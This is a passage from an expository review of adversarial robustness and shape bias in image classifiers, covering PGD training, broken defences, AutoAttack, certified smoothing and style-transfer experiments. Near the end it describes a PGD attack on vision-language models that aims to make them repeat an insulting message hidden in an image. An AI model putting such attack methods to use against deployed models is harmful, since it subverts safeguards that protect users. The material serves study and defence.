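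Under the isoperimetric assumption, any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so a smooth function chosen in advance has only a tiny chance, roughly exp(−nd/L²), of matching the noise in n labels. With p parameters, there are roughly exp(p) different functions for a network to choose from, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters if the fit need not be smooth. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, parameters. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount. A large network is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Prach and Lampert trained networks with the Lipschitz constant L fixed at 1 that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images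 robustly but did much worse on test images, so their size was not the limitation.

### Training that passes over robust solutions

Gradient descent can settle on a non-robust network even when a small robust one would fit the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). They assume that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, training tends towards networks that separate the classes with the smallest possible weights, and they showed that these networks are non-robust.

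A linear classifier shows how a small change can cross the decision boundary even when the training images are far apart. If 100 training images are vectors of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another, any two are 141 apart. The smallest weight vector that scores each image +1 or −1 to match its label is the sum of the images, each multiplied by its label, divided by 10,000. The boundary is then only 10 from each image, because an attacker can move along the weight vector and shift all 100 images' contributions to the score in the same direction. A network with one ReLU unit per training image, each active only near its image, could withstand any change shorter than 50.

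Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the result to clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). The same preference for small weights produces networks that classify new examples well but are fragile, even though robust networks exist. Melamed and colleagues (2023) found that when data is confined to a few dimensions, training hardly changes the weights in the unused directions, so an attacker can exploit the random starting values that remain. This fits Kindermans and Staats's finding that most successful attacks move inputs off the data manifold. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) shows that adversarial examples exist even for networks whose weights are all random, which implies that the weakness can exist without training.

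These proofs do not cover photographs, which are not close to being at right angles to one another, or most image networks, which have many layers. But Gilmer and colleagues observed something similar on the spheres. They started the quadratic network at a solution with no errors and trained it further on a million examples. The average loss on test points kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again.

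### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Gilmer and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Tsipras and colleagues. In Gilmer's spheres model, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors, but in Tsipras's model it must make more. Ford and colleagues suggest that both could hold for photographs, because geometry may set a limit that current networks are nowhere near. They also found that adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on clean images, improves it on noisy ones.

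In principle, adding data can test whether the classes overlap. If Tsipras and colleagues' model describes photographs, the best robust classifier will stay less accurate than the best ordinary one however large the training set. If the classes are separate and the problem is too little data, the gap should eventually close. The evidence so far is mixed. Robust accuracy rises with more data, but Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small MNIST training sets and reduced it on large ones. No existing dataset is large enough to show where either trend ends.

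Prach and Lampert's theorem covers every learning algorithm, so for their task, no change of training method could produce a robust network with the same data and architecture. If gradient descent were the cause of adversarial examples, a different method could. On CIFAR-10, they trained a single architecture to 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and, with another, to 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. They found no way to train it to do well on both measures.

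## Defences and how they are tested

Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training perturbed each training image with a single gradient step, which left the networks open to attacks that take many steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single step with a longer search, and most robust classifiers since then have used variations on this method. Many other defences seemed to work but then failed under better attacks, so researchers have had to improve the tests along with the defences.

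### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on the attacked images. If training brought the expression close to zero, almost no image would have a successful perturbation within the budget, because the loss would be low even for the worst perturbation.

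Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each training update works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
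4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update the weights by an ordinary gradient step computed on the final image.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained its CIFAR-10 networks against an attack that took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels in total. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as it would without the attack. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps.

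Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient computed at the attacked image. If the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, this gradient shows how to change the weights to lower the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for ReLU networks and PGD, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The method also depends on PGD finding perturbations that are nearly as harmful as the worst possible ones. To check this, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. The experiment can't rule out rare, much more harmful perturbations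 that gradient searches miss.

Versions of adversarial training that used less computation failed. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle only the narrow set of images those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify images with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a network ten times wider than the standard design. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

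The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Perturbations made for a normally trained copy of the network hardly transferred, leaving accuracy at 86.0%, but those made for a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients give the attack no useful direction, and the measured accuracy looks the same in both cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers who know the whole network, but none had been proved so. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the paper's attacks defeated six completely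 and the seventh partly.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour of neural networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere.

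Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass, so the network's output was unchanged. In the backward pass, they replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp. The resulting gradient is slightly inaccurate, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against a weaker attack than this one.

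Other defences hid the gradient with randomness. If a program resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. An attacker can solve this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. PixelDefend, another of the seven, uses a second network to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. This takes a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit as it passes back through them, so Athalye and colleagues again used a simple approximation for the backward pass.

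| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under attack that the designers claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or a subset of its pixels | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The defences in the table were tested on different datasets and with different perturbation budgets, so the table can't be used to rank them. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. Both kept their claimed accuracy, but the accuracy claimed for the variant was only 16%, at half the usual perturbation budget.

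Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One is that one-step attacks do better than many-step attacks, and another is that attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access. A third is that random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed. Accuracy may also stay above zero even when perturbations can be any size, although an attacker could then turn every picture into the same grey square. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results, where perturbations transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access left it at 80%.

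Failed attacks cannot prove that a defence works, so Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, designed against the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. The result depends on the attacker's skill and effort, and the attacker is often the defence's own designer. Croce and colleagues note that Tramèr and colleagues later broke many defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

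### A standard set of attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning for each defence. AutoAttack corrects two weaknesses in ordinary PGD.

One weakness of standard PGD is its fixed step size. AutoAttack's version starts with steps of 2ε, so it can cross the whole allowed range in one step. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

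The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2. The softmax probability of the top class is 0.98, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but the computer now rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero. A network can therefore look robust simply because its scores are large. Croce and Hein added a loss that does not depend on the scale:

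−(z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 at either scale. It becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score. For one CIFAR-10 network, the improved PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

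AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two run an improved version of projected gradient descent (PGD), each with a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth tries random changes, without using gradients, and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

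Adversarial training held up much better. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD was roughly right for that network. On their MNIST network, the attack without gradients reduced accuracy the most, to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack, so some errors were hard to find by following gradients.

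RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and Croce and colleagues restricted the leaderboard to networks on which the test is reliable. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, use randomness when classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these features often make attacks fail without making the network more robust. This rule also excludes defences that use randomness effectively. The organisers rerun every evaluation, and the software flags results that look unreliable. Because designers could tune a defence to AutoAttack's four known attacks, anyone may submit the result of a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score.

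### Guarantees from random noise

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a certificate that works for any network design in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method builds a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

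Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in Ford and colleagues' formula for errors in noise. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

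The proof works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small distance. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with label A cannot change much. It falls fastest if the region with label A ends at a flat boundary and the perturbation heads straight for it. The share is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst. At length 0.64, the share can fall to one half, and the runner-up may tie with the top class. The smoothed classifier's prediction is therefore guaranteed not to change under any shorter perturbation. Ford and colleagues' formula also gives 0.64 here, but for an ordinary network this is only an estimate of the distance to the nearest error.

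Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive label A, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.9. More noise raises the limit, but the network must then recognise noisier pictures. Certifying a single image also takes thousands of runs of the network.

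The guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm and is much weaker under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 covers all changes of up to just under 3 levels per pixel value, while the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8 levels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers changes of less than half a level. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training for large budgets on datasets like CIFAR-10.

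On easier data, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy can be nearly equal. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network whose robust accuracy had been proven, by a different method, to be at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2024

AutoAttack lets researchers compare networks from different years. The table follows the CIFAR-10 record at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using figures from Croce and Hein, Croce and colleagues, and *VanillaBench*.

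| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Part of the networks' gain from 2019 to 2021 came from training on images from outside CIFAR-10. In March 2021, the best network trained without such images reached 64.64%, with synthetic images added to its training set. These gains fit the view that a shortage of data is one cause of poor robustness, but the networks also grew, so the table does not separate the effect of more data from that of larger networks. Amini and colleagues' method, MeanSparse, modifies a robust network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal features.

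On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a network from 2019 had a robust accuracy of 27.6% when Croce and Hein tested it on 1,000 images. The most robust network in *VanillaBench*, a transformer with the MeanSparse modification, has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. A chart caption in the same paper gives a range that reaches 64%, but 62.12% is the top score in the results. Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, where the best robust accuracy is 44.78% at a budget of 8/255.

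In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks on large sets of synthetic CIFAR-10 images to see how far larger networks and datasets could raise these scores. Robust accuracy rose with network and dataset size, but with a plateau near 90%. Higher-quality synthetic images made training more efficient. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to attacked images that also mislead people. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues summarise these findings in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

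The plateau at 90% is an extrapolation, because no network on the leaderboard is within 14 points of it. If some attacked images look like another class, a person would no longer give them their original labels, so 100% is the wrong target at this budget. This helps explain the gap between 90% and 100%, but not why the best network is still at 75%.

The leaderboard has changed little since. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) found no network on it from after 2024. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or further gains may cost too much. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*. They cite Bartoldson and colleagues' results as a sign that scaling up current adversarial training is highly inefficient and that the field needs a different approach. Bartoldson is also a co-author of *Get Rich or Die Scaling*.

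### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would score. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is on average. Where no published figure existed for the same architecture, the second column uses the figure for a similar architecture.

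| Dataset and budget | Behind the same or a similar architecture | Behind exactly the same architecture | Behind the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The comparison between networks with the same architecture is the fairest, but it covers only 90 of the networks and relies on published accuracies instead of newly trained pairs. For ImageNet, the ordinary networks' scores come from an older training recipe than the best available, so adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by more than 8.5 points. The last column overstates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks have different designs and some were trained on huge collections of extra images.

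Clean and robust accuracy have nevertheless risen together over time. New robust ImageNet networks averaged 62.56% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. Better designs and more data seem to improve both measures, although adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy somewhat for a given design. These gains are consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible classifier, because current networks may be well short of that limit.

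Designers who worry more about random disturbances than about attackers can avoid some of the loss of accuracy on clean images that comes with adversarial training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods, using 229 networks and seven datasets, on robustness to the worst perturbation and on the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer correct. Adversarial training improved both, and in most cases it did better on random perturbations than methods designed for them. Those methods kept higher clean accuracy, and their performance dropped less from training to test images, but they protected less against attacks.

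### More ordinary data and more computation at test time

Adversarial training on billions of images would take a great deal of computation, so it matters whether ordinary training on more data also makes networks robust. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 existing vision models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways, including overlaid geometric patterns, common image corruptions and artistic renderings. They did not limit the size of the changes or use the models' gradients to choose them.

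An attack succeeded if it made a model mislabel an image that it had labelled correctly before. On average, the success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data. The fitted line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, so a dataset about 18,000 times larger reduces successful attacks by roughly a third. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a success rate 13.4 points lower.

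These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, and the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The choice of data seems to matter as well. The lowest success rate, 10.3%, was for DINOv2-G, a self-supervised model trained on carefully selected data. Models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. Because the researchers did not search for the most harmful small changes, the study does not show that ordinary training protects against them.

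Another option is to spend more computation when the model answers. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that language models resist many text attacks better when they reason for longer. The gain for images was small. McDonald and colleagues report that attacks on the images given to one reasoning model succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. They propose that extra computation helps only if training has already taught the model to interpret attacked images.

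One experiment used three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. The models had similar designs, but one had no adversarial training, one had a moderate amount and one had extensive training. The test picture showed baseball players and contained an insulting message. The attacker used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to try to make the model repeat the message. In half of the runs, the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the picture, so the model could use its computation to follow a safe instruction.

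The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is lower when the model is closer to repeating the message. After 300 steps against the model with no adversarial training, the attack reached a loss of 2.0 without the instruction and succeeded outright with it. For the moderately trained model, the instruction made almost no difference, with losses of 7.0 and 7.2. For the most robust model, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. Each condition had only two runs, and the loss does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

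In the same paper, less robust models also benefited from extra computation when attack budgets were smaller. Longer reasoning became more useful to a larger model, InternVL 3.5, after the researchers adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. Computation at test time therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

### Perturbations outside the training budget

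Adversarial training minimises the loss only over the perturbations its designers chose. Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ perturbations alone gives limited protection under other norms. Mądry and colleagues were more hopeful about MNIST, where their ℓ∞-trained network kept fairly good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 4.5. But they measured this accuracy with PGD, so it is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and gradient attacks had already failed to find some of the network's errors under ℓ∞. Its accuracy also dropped sharply under ℓ∞ perturbations slightly larger than the 0.3 used in training.

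Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with visible changes. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with coloured geometric patterns laid over half of the training images. This made the networks better at handling patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Six people who labelled pictures from ten ImageNet classes under such patterns were right more than 93% of the time, even at the patterns' highest opacity.

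## Images in which shape and texture disagree

Adversarial attacks show that a network can fail, but they reveal little about how it recognises an ordinary photograph. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and a network could identify the cat from either. In the 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether networks use shape or texture, and ordinary test images could not settle the question.

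One view was that a network recognises objects by their shape, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognising an object from its parts. Pictures of what the late layers respond to often showed parts of objects, which fit this view. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also reported that Inception networks develop a preference for shape during training on ImageNet, although it compared shape with colour rather than texture.

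The other view was that a network mostly recognises textures, such as fur or feathers. Networks could still label pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no texture. Gatys and colleagues had found in 2015 that a linear classifier given a summary of an image's textures could label the image almost as well as a full network.

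In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognize objects mainly by shape (the shape hypothesis) or by texture (the texture hypothesis). Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but they might have failed only because such pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet. A fairer test needed pictures in which shape indicates one class and texture another.

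### How the experiment worked

The researchers made the test pictures in four steps:

1. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. Five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and six are everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven).
2. They collected 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, this was typically a patch of skin or fur. For an object such as a bottle, it was a picture filled with many bottles.
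3. They replaced every picture that any of four ImageNet networks mislabelled, so that each network could recognise both cues separately.
4. They merged objects with textures by style transfer, making five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category.

Style transfer redraws a photograph of an object in the texture of another image. The program passes an image through a convolutional network and adjusts the image's pixels step by step. The adjustments make the network's activations more like those for the photograph, which preserves the layout. They also make the correlations between activations, which ignore position, more like those for the texture image.

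Pairing 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories gave 1,280 pictures. In 80 of them, shape and texture belong to the same category, so the analysis covers the other 1,200. The two cues are not perfectly separate, since a picture full of bottles also contains their outlines. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples of textures that contain shape information.

Ten people labelled all 1,280 pictures in a laboratory. In each trial, a square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, followed by the picture for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200. The person then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the picture, but only 200 fits the stated total of 2,200.) The noise pattern, called a mask, leaves the brain little chance to go back over the picture, which makes the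 comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The instructions asked people to click on the category they saw and said that no answer was right or wrong.

Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same pictures. The researchers converted each network's 1,000 classes to the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

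People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top label for a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network can have a high shape bias while labelling few pictures by their shape. These answers are common. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture answer for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%, but its answer matched neither cue for the other 40% of the pictures.

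Several control experiments support the main result. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore shape and click on the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias. A network trained on Open Images, another photo collection, preferred texture about as much as one trained on ImageNet. The researchers also made conflict pictures without style transfer, by filling one object's silhouette with another's texture. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the pictures are made.

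### Training on painted photographs

If texture is enough to label ImageNet photographs, a network trained on them need not learn shape. To make texture unreliable, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture has the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushwork unrelated to its class replaces its fur. They used a different, faster style-transfer method than the one used to make the conflict pictures, so a network could not do well on the conflict test merely by getting used to one technique.

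Stylized-ImageNet is harder to classify than ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet had the correct label among its five highest-scoring classes 79.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for one trained and tested on ImageNet. Training on stylised pictures carried over to ordinary photographs, with 82.6% accuracy by the same measure, but training on ordinary photographs gave only 16.4% on stylised pictures.

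Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture. The researchers then compared four versions of the network on three other measures. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects and draws boxes around them, and higher is better. The corruption error averages the network's errors across 15 kinds of image damage from the ImageNet-C benchmark, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

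| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both datasets improved detection and reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Further training on ordinary photographs raised ImageNet accuracy slightly above the original level.

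The network trained only on stylised pictures did not improve on these measures, even though its shape bias had risen to 81%. Its error was lower for all three kinds of noise but much higher for changes in brightness, JPEG compression and some kinds of blur. On a separate set of distortions, including random noise and low contrast, it did better than the ordinary network in nearly every case except blurring. Geirhos and colleagues took the results as evidence that relying on shape makes a network robust, since noise or snow disturbs local texture but leaves the outline fairly stable.

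### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks learn texture more easily than shape by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images that could be labeled by either. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, because naming the large letter and naming the small one have the same 26 answers and differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to learn the large letter.

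The researchers then examined the standard cropping procedure for training ImageNet networks, which cuts a random piece from each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece may show plenty of an animal's fur but not its outline. Always cropping at the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in three other architectures.

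Random changes to the appearance of the training images had a similar effect. Applied on its own to half of the images, colour distortion raised the shape bias to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and noise to 30.7%, while rotating the images made no difference. Combining all three with larger crops, more frequent changes and longer training raised the shape bias further, to 62.2%. Accuracy on a set of hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 71.1%.

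The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But SimCLR also distorts and blurs its training images, and supervised training on images altered in the same way reached 40.4%. Replacing every convolution with self-attention over a small neighbourhood lowered the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

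Networks that classify images by texture can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of a conflict picture from a network's activations. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Accuracy for shape then fell in the final layers, so these networks seem to lose much of their shape information there.

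### Larger models and generative classifiers

Shape bias has risen since 2018, often in models not designed to increase it. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) compared 624 models trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.45). One of them had a shape bias above 60%, although its designers had aimed only at accuracy.

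In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested text-to-image models as classifiers. To classify a picture with a diffusion model such as Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they added noise to the picture and had the model reconstruct it once for each class, using prompts such as "a bad photo of a cat". They chose the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original. They compared these models with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

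| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K | 42% |
| CLIP, with 80 prompts per class | 57% |
| CLIP, with one prompt per class | 80% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | 87% |
| Parti (generative) | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 93% |
| People | 96% |
| Imagen (generative) | 99% |

The two CLIP figures come from the same network, so the wording of the class descriptions alone can change the result by 23 percentage points. The models also differ in size, training data and objective, which makes it hard to say what raised the shape bias.

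Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to remove noise might direct diffusion models towards overall structure. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's shape bias. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the fine texture. When they shrank the test pictures in the same way for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 96%, the same as people's, without changing the network's weights.

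The resizing explanation fits Imagen but not the other two generative models. Jaini and colleagues gave Parti pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512 by 512, both larger than the original 224 by 224. Some later step in those models may also discard fine detail, but the resizing experiment did not test that. The experiment does show that a network can score high without having learned to prefer shape, because removing the competing texture from the picture also raises the score.

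### Training images that follow an infant's development

People may prefer shape partly because they begin life with poor eyesight. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour and cannot see faint contrasts. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements of how vision develops from birth to age 25. They trained networks on photographs degraded to match each age, starting with the newborn's view and slowly restoring sharpness, contrast and colour. They tested the networks only on full-quality pictures.

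A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version with the strongest early degradation had a shape bias of 90%, which is close to adult levels and the same as an earlier figure for four-year-olds. The choice of settings involves a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. One version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, while another reached 70% and its accuracy rose to 65.0%. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

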